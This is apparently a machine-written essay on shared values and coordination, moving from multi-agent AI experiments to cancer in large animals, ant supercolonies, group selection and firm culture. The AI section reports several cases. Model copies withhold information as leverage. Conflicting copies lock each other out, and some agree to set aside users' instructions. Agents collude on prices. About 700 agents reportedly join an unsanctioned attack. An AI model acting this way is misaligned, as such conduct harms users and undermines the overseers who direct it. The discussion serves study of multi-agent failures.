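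Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote longer explanations and then chose whichever option came first, although the experimenters had shuffled the lists. Adding a cue about local culture helped much more. For example, when the prompt placed the players in Nottingham, models nearly always chose Saturday night, as people tended to do.

### When helping costs nothing

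The agents in these games had little or no opportunity to talk. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave agents free communication and a simple way to help each other. Each run used ten copies of one model, all instructed to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue.

The ten agents began with different pieces of information, 100 in all. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held which piece. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks without limit, and they kept any piece they sent. Over 20 rounds, a simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted tasks promptly completed about 204 tasks.

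An agent earned revenue for each finished task it submitted, but nothing for sending information. So although the copies had the same weights and instructions, their earnings were counted separately. An agent that cared only about its own earnings would have had no reason either to help or to refuse.

Yadav and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models. To find out why agents fell short, they also ran a version in which the system made all the necessary requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In another version, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives tasks completed as a share of the simple program's total.

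| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95 per cent when it did not have to rely on other copies for answers, so it could do the work, but it reached only 15 per cent when all it had to do was answer requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it and submitting tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both.

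The notes that agents wrote before acting support this reading of o3. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, while none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and the copies had no reason to bargain. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such notes may rationalise a choice instead of causing it.

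The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to share is weaker. In the ordinary game it answered 95 per cent of requests and completed far more tasks than when requests were automatic. If it were simply unwilling to share, automatic requests should not have made it do so much worse. The steady flow of requests may have changed its behaviour in some other way.

Paying an agent $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task, raised o3's output by 191 per cent. Telling agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit immediately raised it by 83 per cent without changing anyone's payoff. So o3 may have struggled partly because it didn't take "cooperate" to mean "answer every request".

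A model's general ability did not predict how well its copies worked together. The correlation between the models' output and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, was 0.16. The sample of eight models, all from 2025, is too small to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

### Work that has to fit together

In many projects, agents must not only share information but also make their work fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Two copies of a model each had to add one feature to the same program. They worked in separate copies of the program but could message each other at any time. The experimenters then merged their work and tested both features. The pair succeeded only if every test passed, so both agents were judged by the same measure,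 although each saw only the description of its own feature.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, while a single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. The single agent saw both feature descriptions, so some of the gap comes from dividing up the information. The pair could have overcome this by sending each other their descriptions.

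The agents used as many as a fifth of their steps to communicate, yet pairs that could talk did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. Messages did reduce conflicts in which both agents edited the same lines. When an agent sent a plan at the start, 29 per cent of attempts had such conflicts, compared with 51 per cent otherwise. But avoiding each other's lines was not enough to make the features work together. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code had to use.

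Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42 per cent, one agent had explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if it had not. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26 per cent communication broke down, for instance because an agent did not answer a question. Khatua and colleagues suggest that developers train models to distrust claims they cannot check. This is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a teammate whose work is in a separate copy of the program, where the agent cannot check it.

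On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, some decline would be expected even without coordination problems. For example, if each agent's part succeeded independently with probability 0.83, two agents would succeed 69 per cent of the time, three 57 per cent and four 47 per cent. The observed rates for three and four agents were lower than this, although the sample was small.

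Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes much larger groups, including one experiment in which 45 copies of a model got the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The copies shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A group of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write). Agents that worked separately, each searching an assigned part of the code, found 21 while processing 6.5 million tokens.

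About half of the group's findings were in areas that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the areas that both covered, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Still, the group's members coordinated usefully by building their own tools and specialising in different kinds of flaw. The task was favourable because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the other agents' work.

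Anthropic then asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each group consisted of copies of one model, which shared a forum and a code repository. Agents could propose changes to the game, but each change had to be merged into the common version before it took effect. For older models, the share of proposals that got merged fell steeply as groups grew. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were completed.

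Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview got most of their proposals merged, mainly by keeping to their own files. This avoided conflicts but meant that they hardly worked together. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the comparison, was the only one that both edited shared files and got most of its changes merged.

Telling agents which teams to form or naming one of them chief executive made little difference to these results. Every group produced a poor game that was hard to learn and ran at the wrong speed for human players. The newer models were better at combining their changes, but Anthropic thought they still needed a lot of human direction to make a game worth playing.

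### When copies are too much alike

Similarity helps copies choose the same option, but it is a disadvantage when they need to choose different ones. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment with nothing to give them different roles, and 18 of them created a separate line of development called "mvp-game-loop".

When Anthropic asked agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half chose to build either a program that simulates light rays or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

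Copies of one model could also make the same mistakes. Different people who face the same decision usually make different errors, some of which cancel out. If copies make the same error, the whole system may fail at once. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they sent requests up to 30 times a second. During one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

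Similarity also did not make copies trustworthy partners. When Anthropic's agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then all stopped cooperating at the same time, which reduced everyone's reward. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different histories and will not all be based on one model. That variation would reduce these failures but also remove some of the similarity that helps copies match each other's choices.

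### Copies with different instructions

Anthropic also told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, but assigned each a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. They worked for four hours, and Anthropic repeated this 120 times with each model.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down each other's work. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, either one agent ended the run by locking the others out or the agents never reached a settlement.

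The newer Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Agents sometimes apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide between the instructions. In several runs they instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. These copies ended the conflict by agreeing among themselves to set aside what their users had asked for.

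Copies can also coordinate well while pursuing separate aims. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Their payoffs differed, but all of them could gain by keeping prices high, and the list showed what the others were doing.

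METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack in July. AI agents can therefore also coordinate without being asked, even when not all of them take part.

### Which failures shrink as models improve?

Hammond and colleagues expect problems among agents with the same goal to become less common as models get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They think the remaining dangers will be greatest when agents have only a moment to act or can't easily communicate. The experiments support these predictions more for some kinds of failure than for others.

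Copies of one model have become much better at combining information in at least one case. Anthropic gave groups of four copies a choice between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts that every member knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members knew showed that the other was better. To choose well, members had to bring up what only they knew, and the rest had to take it seriously. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 copies chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single copy with all the facts was right almost every time, so even the best groups were less accurate when the information was divided among members.

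Newer models' success in merging code suggests that they have also become better at fitting pieces of work together. Khatua and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore understate what current models can do. Only a repeat of the test with newer models would show whether pairs have caught up with a single agent.

There is less evidence that models are getting better at handling the lack of an agreed convention. In Cat and Dog, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when given more time to reason. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and the small Qwen3-14B did better than a much larger model from the same family. Hayler and colleagues conclude that neither greater ability nor more reasoning reliably improves this kind of coordination. A stronger model may be better at finding reasons why its own code is the natural one,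 and so more willing to risk leaving the wall up.

Failures of shared aims follow another pattern, in which the more effective remedy varies by model. o3 had the skill to do the work but fell well short, and a small payment for sharing helped it more than clearer instructions did. Clearer instructions helped more than payment for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which also fell well short. A developer who saw only the low totals would not know which remedy to use. Yadav and colleagues could tell the two kinds of failure apart only by taking over one side of the exchange.

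Truces became far more common with newer models in the programming conflict, which gives some reason to expect that newer models will handle clashing aims better. But Anthropic did not find that the most capable models were consistently the most peaceful. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents often locked the others out before they reversed course and negotiated. Their greater skill made them faster at winning a conflict as well as better at ending one. Developers also change much more than a model's general ability between generations, so it's hard to tell whether the improvement came from greater ability or from training that affected how the models treat each other.

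## Why do shared genes unite a body but not a species?

Hanson doubted that large systems will share values, partly because values are more unified within one brain than within a family or a species. Biologists have studied a similar pattern in cells and animals, with shared genes in place of shared values.

Genes can stand in for values only in the limited sense described earlier, where two cells have matching interests if natural selection favours the same outcomes for both. Selection spreads gene variants that lead to more copies of themselves, so a biologist can work out which outcomes it favours for a cell or an ant.

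In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping another individual at one's own expense. Suppose an act of help costs the helper c offspring and gives the recipient b more. If r is their relatedness, a variant that causes such help will spread when

rb > c

This is *Hamilton's rule*, which can be derived from a simplified count of gene copies. Suppose each individual has one copy of the gene and a share p of the population carries the variant. The recipient then carries the variant with probability r + (1 − r)p, so each act of help changes the number of carriers by b[r + (1 − r)p] − c. It changes the total population by b − c. The variant becomes more common if the change in carriers is more than p times the change in population, which simplifies to rb > c whatever the value of p.

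| Recipient | Relatedness | Benefit needed to justify a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | More than 1 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | More than 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | More than 8 |
| Random member of the population | 0 | No benefit is large enough |

Clones are in much the same position as members with fully shared values, since selection favours any help between them that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Full siblings resemble the team members in the earlier example who valued a colleague's income half as much as their own. They have reason both to help each other and to compete.

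The last row holds even though any two people have almost identical DNA. Helping a stranger increases the helper's gene variants and the rival variants in their existing proportions, so the helper's variants don't become any more common.

Living near relatives can also cancel the advantage of helping them. *Limited dispersal and an unexpected aggression pattern in a native supercolonial ant* notes that relatives who cooperate may also compete with each other locally. If a bird helps her sister raise three more chicks on an island with no spare food, those chicks may take the food that three of her own would have eaten.

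### How bodies keep their cells' interests matched

An animal's body can contain millions to quadrillions of cells, all descended from one fertilised egg, so they start out as clones. A skin cell that dies to protect the body loses nothing in Hamilton's terms, because the body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes.

Starting again from a single cell also stops genetic differences among a body's cells from building up over generations. A mutation in the egg ends up in every cell of the new body, so selection acts on what it does to the whole body. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lacks this protection because it forms a body when separate cells crawl together. About a fifth of the cells die to make a stalk that lifts the rest, which become spores. When unrelated strains mix, a strain can gain by supplying less than its share of the stalk.

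Most animals have a further safeguard. Early in development, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm (the *germ line*) separate from the rest of the body (the *soma*). *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease* (2026) points out that mutations in the soma do not pass to offspring. A line of liver cells that multiplies at the expense of its neighbours may grow for years, but it dies with the body. The rare known exceptions include the contagious tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils, in which living cancer cells move from one animal to another. Almost every other cancer arises anew in each body, so selection can't build on its adaptations over many lifetimes.

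Within a body's lifetime, selection can still favour cells that don't cooperate. Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* that cancer cells can multiply, survive and take resources better than normal cells. A cancer cell shares nearly all its genes with its neighbours, but not the mutations that make it divide.

### Why size should make this harder

Suppose each member of a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of diverging, independently of the others. The chance that none of n members diverges is

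(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Members | Chance that none diverges | Average number that diverge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | practically nil | 100 |

A million members would have a 99 per cent chance of complete agreement only if each one's chance of diverging fell to about 1 in 100 million.

The expected share of divergent members stays at 0.01 per cent however large the system is. If each member has one vote, a hundred dissenters in a million will hardly matter. A LessWrong commenter made roughly this point, who thought a galactic federation could tolerate a few weak rebels. With cancer, however, the descendants of a single cell can kill the whole body, so large animals should suffer far more from it than small ones.

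They should suffer more still if they also live longer. A cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous. If it needs six, and the chance of each grows in proportion to time, the chance of having all six grows with the sixth power of time. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives the approximation

K ≈ Dt⁶

where K is a species' underlying cancer risk, D its body size and t its lifespan. Doubling size doubles the risk, while doubling lifespan multiplies it by 64.

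The epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed in the 1970s that animals do not fit this expectation. According to Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017), in *Peto's Paradox*, people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. The formula would make people's underlying risk 1,000 × 30⁶, or roughly 700 billion, times that of mice, but the two species' cancer rates do not differ dramatically. *Peto's paradox* is the observation that cancer rates do not increase across species in proportion to cell number and lifespan.

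The expected pattern does appear within a species. Taller people get more cancer than shorter people, and *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (2026) notes that cancer deaths also rise with size across dog breeds. Members of one species have similar defences against cancer, so those with more cells have a higher risk.

### What happens across species

Comparing cancer risk across species requires many animals with known causes of death, which zoo records provide. Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, used data on 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species, including post-mortem results for 11,840. The risk of dying from cancer fell by about 2.8 per cent with each doubling of body mass, which was not a statistically significant change. For species with an adult life expectancy of 27 years, the modelled risk is 3.8 per cent for a 1-kilogram animal and 2.9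 per cent for one weighing about a tonne. Doubling life expectancy raised the risk by about a quarter, also not significantly, whereas the formula implies a 64-fold increase.

Compton, Harris and colleagues counted all the tumours that vets found after death, including those that had not killed the animal, in 16,049 records from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. The share of animals with any tumour rose by 2.1 percentage points with each tenfold increase in body mass. The share with a malignant tumour, one that invades other tissue, rose by 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant.

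The later journal version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), reports a link between body mass and malignancy only after adjusting for gestation length. Species with longer gestation tend to be larger but get less cancer, which partly hides the effect of size.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, drew a much stronger conclusion from 263 species, rejecting the paradox because malignancy rose with body mass in birds and mammals. The slope was 0.126, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.029 to 0.221, which excludes zero. They modelled the number of cancers in each species rather than the percentage of animals affected, because they thought percentages had led others to underestimate the effect of size.

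But Butler and colleagues also found that birds and mammals whose body size had evolved quickly had less cancer than their size alone would predict. They estimated that this rapid evolution was associated with a 56 per cent lower rate of malignancy in the Asian elephant, giving it about the rate expected in an animal a tenth of its size.

Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed* that Butler's group had misunderstood the paradox. Peto had compared how much cancer animals get with the enormous amount their cell numbers imply, and a modest rise in cancer with body size leaves most of that gap unexplained. They also questioned the evidence on fast evolution, because the measure of speed counts lineages that quickly became smaller as well as those that became larger, and a small animal might have inherited strong defences from a larger ancestor.

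Lynch thinks Butler's results contradict the strict version of the paradox, that size makes no difference to cancer risk, but not the looser version, that large animals get less cancer than their size suggests. Only the looser version matters for the calculation of divergence, and none of these studies found that cancer risk increases nearly in proportion to size.

The exact effect of size is much less certain. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed several of the datasets and found that malignancy rose with body mass in mammals and amphibians, but that cancer deaths in mammals fell slightly as body mass rose. Both results can be true, because a tumour may have to grow larger to kill a larger animal, and zoos may take better care of their larger animals.

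Dujon and colleagues randomly reassigned the number of post-mortems among species, and the rise in mammal malignancy remained significant in 42 of 50 trials. Many species had only a few dozen records, and captivity itself may affect cancer. The researchers concluded that the data could neither confirm nor reject the paradox.

### Why large bodies don't fall apart

The calculation's assumption that each member's chance of diverging stays the same as the system grows does not hold in mammals. In *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022) sequenced DNA from 208 tiny intestinal glands from 56 animals of 16 species. Mouse cells gained about 796 single-letter mutations a year and human cells about 47. Although the species differed about 40,000-fold in mass and 30-fold in lifespan, the number of mutations per cell at the end of life differed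 only about threefold.

The mutation rate followed lifespan much more closely than mass. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* also describes a study of blood stem cells in which human cells had many more mutations than mouse cells by the end of life, so the pattern may not hold in every tissue. Even where it does, it can't fully explain the paradox, because if a human cell and a mouse cell end up with the same number of mutations, the human still has 1,000 times as many cells that might turn cancerous.

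Large animals therefore need other defences, which have drawbacks of their own. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses evidence that bowhead whales are unusually good at maintaining their DNA.

*Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals* (2020) argues that none of this is paradoxical in evolutionary terms, because large, long-lived animals face the strongest selection for defences against cancer. A whale that died of cancer before breeding would leave no descendants to inherit its weakness.

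Bodies thus show that growth need not bring more harmful divergence. But their defences evolved because many separate bodies competed over many generations and the ones that failed died out. A single system covering the whole world would have no rivals, so selection could not act on it in this way.

### From families of ants to supercolonies

A typical ant colony is a family. One queen lays the eggs, and her daughters raise the young and defend the nest. Few of the daughters breed, but copies of their genes reach the next generation through the sisters who become queens.

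Interests align less closely in an ant colony than in a body. Male ants develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes, so a father passes all his genes to each daughter. If the queen mated once, her daughters are related to each other by 3/4. A worker is related to her brothers by only 1/4, but to her own sons by 1/2. In species whose workers can lay unfertilised eggs, a worker therefore passes on more of her genes by replacing brothers with sons, although other workers often destroy these eggs.

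Adding queens weakens the match much further. If N unrelated queens, each mated once, contribute equally, a worker's average relatedness to the young females in the nest is 3/(4N). With 100 queens it is 0.0075, and selection favors helping only if the recipients gain more than 133 times as much reproductive success as the worker loses.

Some ants nevertheless cooperate on a very large scale. The Argentine ant has spread from South America to several other continents, where it forms *supercolonies*, networks of nests with many queens and free movement between nests. Moffett (2019) calls them the largest recorded societies of multicellular organisms. One supercolony spans 1,000 kilometres in California, 6,000 in Europe and 2,800 in Australia, and its Californian part may contain a trillion ants.

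For *Evolution of supercolonies*, Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002) collected ants from 33 places along the coasts of southern Europe and put pairs of workers in a small vial for ten minutes. The ants belonged to two supercolonies. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, even if their nests were thousands of kilometres apart. Encounters between workers from different supercolonies led to a death in 235 of 241 trials. The same division remained after 18 months in the laboratory, when none of the original workers could still have been alive.

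Yet the relatedness between nestmates was close to zero. Within the main supercolony, ants from different places also differed considerably in their genes, but those that differed more were no more hostile to each other. Giraud and colleagues suggest that the ants tolerate each other because they carry the same inherited recognition cues. When nests are crowded, colonies with the most common cues fight less with their neighbours and raise more workers, so rare cues disappear. If this is right, sharing these cues keeps the ants at peace even if their interests don't match.

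Ants spread over 6,000 kilometres can also avoid fighting without acting together. Ants in Italy and Spain may treat each other as nestmates, but they don't work on anything together. The review *Supercolonies of ants* (Helanterä, 2022) notes the lack of clear functional organisation above local groups of nests.

### Can a supercolony last?

Helanterä and colleagues (2009), in *Unicolonial ants*, argue that supercolonies begin as families and that their members keep behaving like a family even after the colony has grown enormous. Workers still raise whatever young are in the nest, although these are no longer close relatives. Once relatedness is near zero, selection no longer maintains this behaviour. According to *Genetic clusters and sex-biased gene flow in a unicolonial Formica ant*, selection should instead favour selfish females that develop into queens or produce males.

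Suppose a mutation makes a larva more likely to become a queen instead of a worker. On average, her colony loses some labor, but that loss is spread across thousands of ants, most of which lack the mutation, while the gain goes to her own descendants. If such mutations spread, the colony will eventually have too few workers. The 2009 study therefore predicts that supercolonies are evolutionary dead ends, and compares them with asexual reproduction, which can succeed for a while but tends not to last.

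The family tree of ants gives this argument some support. *Societies Drifting Apart?* reports that the species that form supercolonies are scattered across the tree, and that none has a closest relative that also forms them. We would expect this pattern if supercolonies evolved many times and the lineages that formed them died out before branching into new species. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody has watched a supercolony collapse from selfishness.

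Giraud and colleagues believed that the Argentine ant's vast supercolonies resulted from its arrival in new countries, and that its native colonies were families hostile to their neighbours. Four years later, in *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant*, Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006) reported supercolonies in the ant's native South America too. Nestmate relatedness there was also indistinguishable from zero, but the supercolonies were only 25 to 500 metres wide.

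Pedersen and colleagues think this difference in size is what matters. Where many small supercolonies live side by side, one that fills up with selfish queens can lose its territory to a neighbour, and the selfish variants disappear with it. A supercolony that covers most of a continent's coast has few neighbours to replace it. On this view, the danger comes from both a lack of competitors and low relatedness.

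Relatedness also depends on the population used for comparison. If two supercolonies compete for the same land, an ant may be no more genetically similar to her nestmates than to the rest of her supercolony, but much more similar to her nestmates than to the rival ants. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* argues that the right comparison in such cases is the local competing population. Relatedness measured that way can be well above zero, so Hamilton's rule may favour more help than it would with the usual figures.

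Not all supercolonies have low relatedness. Workers in yellow crazy ant supercolonies are closely related, so selfish behaviour is less likely to evolve there. The Argentine ant's invasive supercolonies are only about a century old, too young to test the prediction. In 2022, Helanterä still described their long-term survival as enigmatic.

### Why selection doesn't work for the good of the species

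A species is less united than a body because some of its members can leave more descendants than others, and these differences carry over from one generation to the next. Size can't be the reason, since a human body has tens of trillions of cells, while the human species has about 8 billion members.

Biologists often used to explain an animal's behaviour by its value to the species. George Williams attacked this habit in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. Selection within a population depends on relative success, so a variant spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals, even if this leaves everyone with fewer offspring.

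The ratio of males to females shows how this happens. Suppose each female can have four offspring, and one male can mate with many females. A population of 100 grows fastest when most of its members are female:

| | 10 males, 90 females | 50 males, 50 females |
|---|---|---|
| Total offspring | 360 | 200 |
| Average per female | 4 | 4 |
| Average per male | 36 | 4 |

In the first population, each of the 360 offspring has a father, so the average male has 36. A parent can therefore expect nine times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. Variants that lead to more sons will spread until the sexes are equally common, when sons lose this advantage (assuming that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise). By then, selection has reduced the population's number of offspring from 360 to 200.

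Williams used the sex ratio to test whether selection served the group. If it did, many species should have a surplus of females, but the well-studied ones had roughly equal numbers of each sex.

### The reply from multilevel selection

Defenders of *multilevel selection* answer that selection also acts between groups and can outweigh selection within them. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and helpers make up 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. If h is the share of helpers in a group, each helper has 5h offspring and each non-helper has 5h + 1.

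| | Helpers before | Offspring of helpers | Offspring of others | Helpers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 320 | 100 | 76% |
| Second group | 20% | 20 | 160 | 11% |
| Both together | 50% | 340 | 260 | 57% |

The share of helpers falls within each group but rises overall because the group with more helpers has many more offspring. If both groups had started with 50 per cent helpers, the overall share would have fallen to 42 per cent.

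Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Each helper gives up 1 offspring and adds 5 to its group. In this example, a helper's relatedness to its whole group, including itself, is 0.36, and 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 offspring it gives up. Because the two approaches agree, many biologists regard them as different ways of doing the same calculation, though they still disagree about which describes the causes better.

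The sex ratio later provided evidence for the defenders as well. In some tiny wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, and their offspring mate there before the daughters fly away. Hamilton showed in 1967 that selection then favours a surplus of daughters. With n mothers, the share of sons should be about

(n − 1)/(2n)

which is a quarter for two mothers and close to a half for many. A lone mother should produce only enough sons to mate with her daughters. Such wasps do produce mostly daughters. Within each place, mothers with more sons still do better than their neighbours, but places with more daughters send out more young overall. Williams accepted in 1992 that selection between groups explains the surplus.

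Neither example gives much support to selection for the good of a whole species. Selection between groups requires that the groups differ and that they compete often enough for the differences to matter. One species rarely replaces another, but the members of a species compete in every generation, so a selfish variant can usually spread long before the damage leads to extinction. Selection between bodies, however, has a greater effect than selection among the cells within them, because the cells of each new body begin almost identical and nearly all the genetic differences are between bodies.

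## Do shared values help firms, and why do they weaken as firms grow?

The cells of a body have matching interests because they share a common descent, but people join a firm as adults with values of their own, and they can leave. Many firms therefore try to hire people who already share their values, or to change the values of those they hire.

Psychologists use *value congruence* to mean that an employee and an organisation attach similar importance to general principles, such as helping others, job security or autonomy. This is looser than shared values as defined earlier. A salesman and his employer may both think high pay is important, yet disagree about how much of the firm's income should go to him.

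### Attitudes, turnover and performance

*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) combined the results of 172 studies of how well people fit their jobs, colleagues and organisations. The table shows the correlations for fit with the organisation, which researchers mostly assessed by comparing values. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Where possible, the figures allow for errors in the questionnaires.

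| Outcome | Correlation with fit | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the organisation | .51 | 44 | 36,093 |
| Job satisfaction | .44 | 65 | 42,922 |
| Intention to quit | −.35 | 43 | 34,276 |
| Actually leaving | −.14 | 10 | 2,157 |
| Helping colleagues and other voluntary contributions | .27 | 13 | 2,122 |
| Performance of assigned tasks | .13 | 17 | 2,860 |
| Overall performance | .07 | 22 | 5,827 |

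When researchers measured fit by values alone, the correlations with attitudes were stronger: .68 for commitment, .51 for satisfaction and −.46 for intention to quit.

Employees who fit in are much more attached to their organisation but only slightly better at their jobs. Fit accounts for about a quarter of the variation in commitment and 0.5 per cent of the variation in overall performance. Its correlation with leaving is also small (−.14) but could matter to an employer. If a fifth of a firm's staff leave in a year, that correlation means about 14 per cent of the better-fitting half leave, compared with 26 per cent of the other half.

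Other reviews found somewhat stronger links between fit and behaviour. *The use of person-organization fit in employment decision making* (2006) gives correlations of .15 with job performance and .24 with turnover, compared with .31 with attitudes. In *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes*, Hoffman and Woehr (2006) put the link with task performance at .28, twice Kristof-Brown's figure.

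Part of the link between fit and performance may come from asking the same person to rate both, since someone who feels at home in a firm may rate their own work more generously. When the same person rated both, Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that fit had a correlation of .18 with performance on assigned tasks and .45 with voluntary contributions. When different people rated them, the correlations were only .04 and .06. For overall performance, the correlation differed little, at .22 with the same rater and .18 with different raters.

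The correlation between fit and commitment also depended heavily on how researchers measured fit. It was .77 when employees judged their own fit, .44 when researchers compared employees' values with their impressions of the organisation's values, and .27 when researchers compared employees' values with information about the organisation's values from other sources. The correlation was weakest with the last method, which comes closest to measuring values that people actually share.

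### Does trust or communication explain the effect?

Shared values might improve attitudes by making colleagues easier to talk to, predict, like or trust. *The Value of Value Congruence* (Edwards and Cable, 2009) compared these four explanations using a survey of 918 employees from four organisations. The survey covered eight values: altruism, relationships, pay, security, authority, prestige, variety and autonomy. The table shows how strongly, on average, shared values were linked to each attitude through each of the four explanations, after allowing for how well the job met the employee's needs.

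| Route | Job satisfaction | Identifying with the organisation | Intention to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | .29 | .23 | .21 |
| Communication | .14 | .10 | .10 |
| Liking | .08 | .08 | .06 |
| Predictability | .01 | .03 | .01 |

Each figure is the product of the links along its route. For example, the link from values to trust was .56 and the link from trust to job satisfaction was .51, which multiply to .29. The rows can't be added because they overlap, since open communication also builds trust. Even so, trust was clearly the most important route.

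Coordinating in the minimum-effort game required players to foresee each other's choices. In the survey, values had only a weak direct link with predictability (.12), and that link depended more on what the organisation valued than on whether the employee agreed. This suggests that these employees' values gave them little help in predicting each other, although people who share values might be expected to use their own motives as a guide. The survey measured attitudes, not joint performance, so it doesn't show that prediction is unimportant for working together.

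Some of the apparent benefit of matching values may also come from what the organisation values. Trust was higher when the employee and the organisation both cared a lot about something than when neither did, even though their values matched equally well.

Because employees answered all the questions themselves, the survey can't show whether shared values or trust came first. Someone who trusts an employer may conclude that they share its values. Edwards and Cable suggest that managers could also build trust directly, for instance by explaining their decisions, regularly answering employees' questions and judging performance fairly.

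### From employees to whole firms

A firm can announce values that few of its members hold. In *The value of corporate culture* (2015), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales found that the values firms proclaim seem irrelevant to their performance. According to their 2013 working paper, 85 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had a web page about their values. Innovation appeared on 80 per cent of company websites, and integrity and respect each appeared on 70 per cent. Firms that advertised integrity were no more profitable than others and faced just as many class-action lawsuits, though their customers were more satisfied. An early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), reports that advertised values were uncorrelated with the values that employees, or even managers, shared.

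Employees' views of their managers were more informative. Guiso and colleagues used employee surveys from 679 firms, which asked whether management's actions matched its words and whether it was honest and ethical. Among the listed firms, those that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity were 0.09 standard deviations more profitable, and their Tobin's q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the firm's assets) was 0.19 standard deviations higher.

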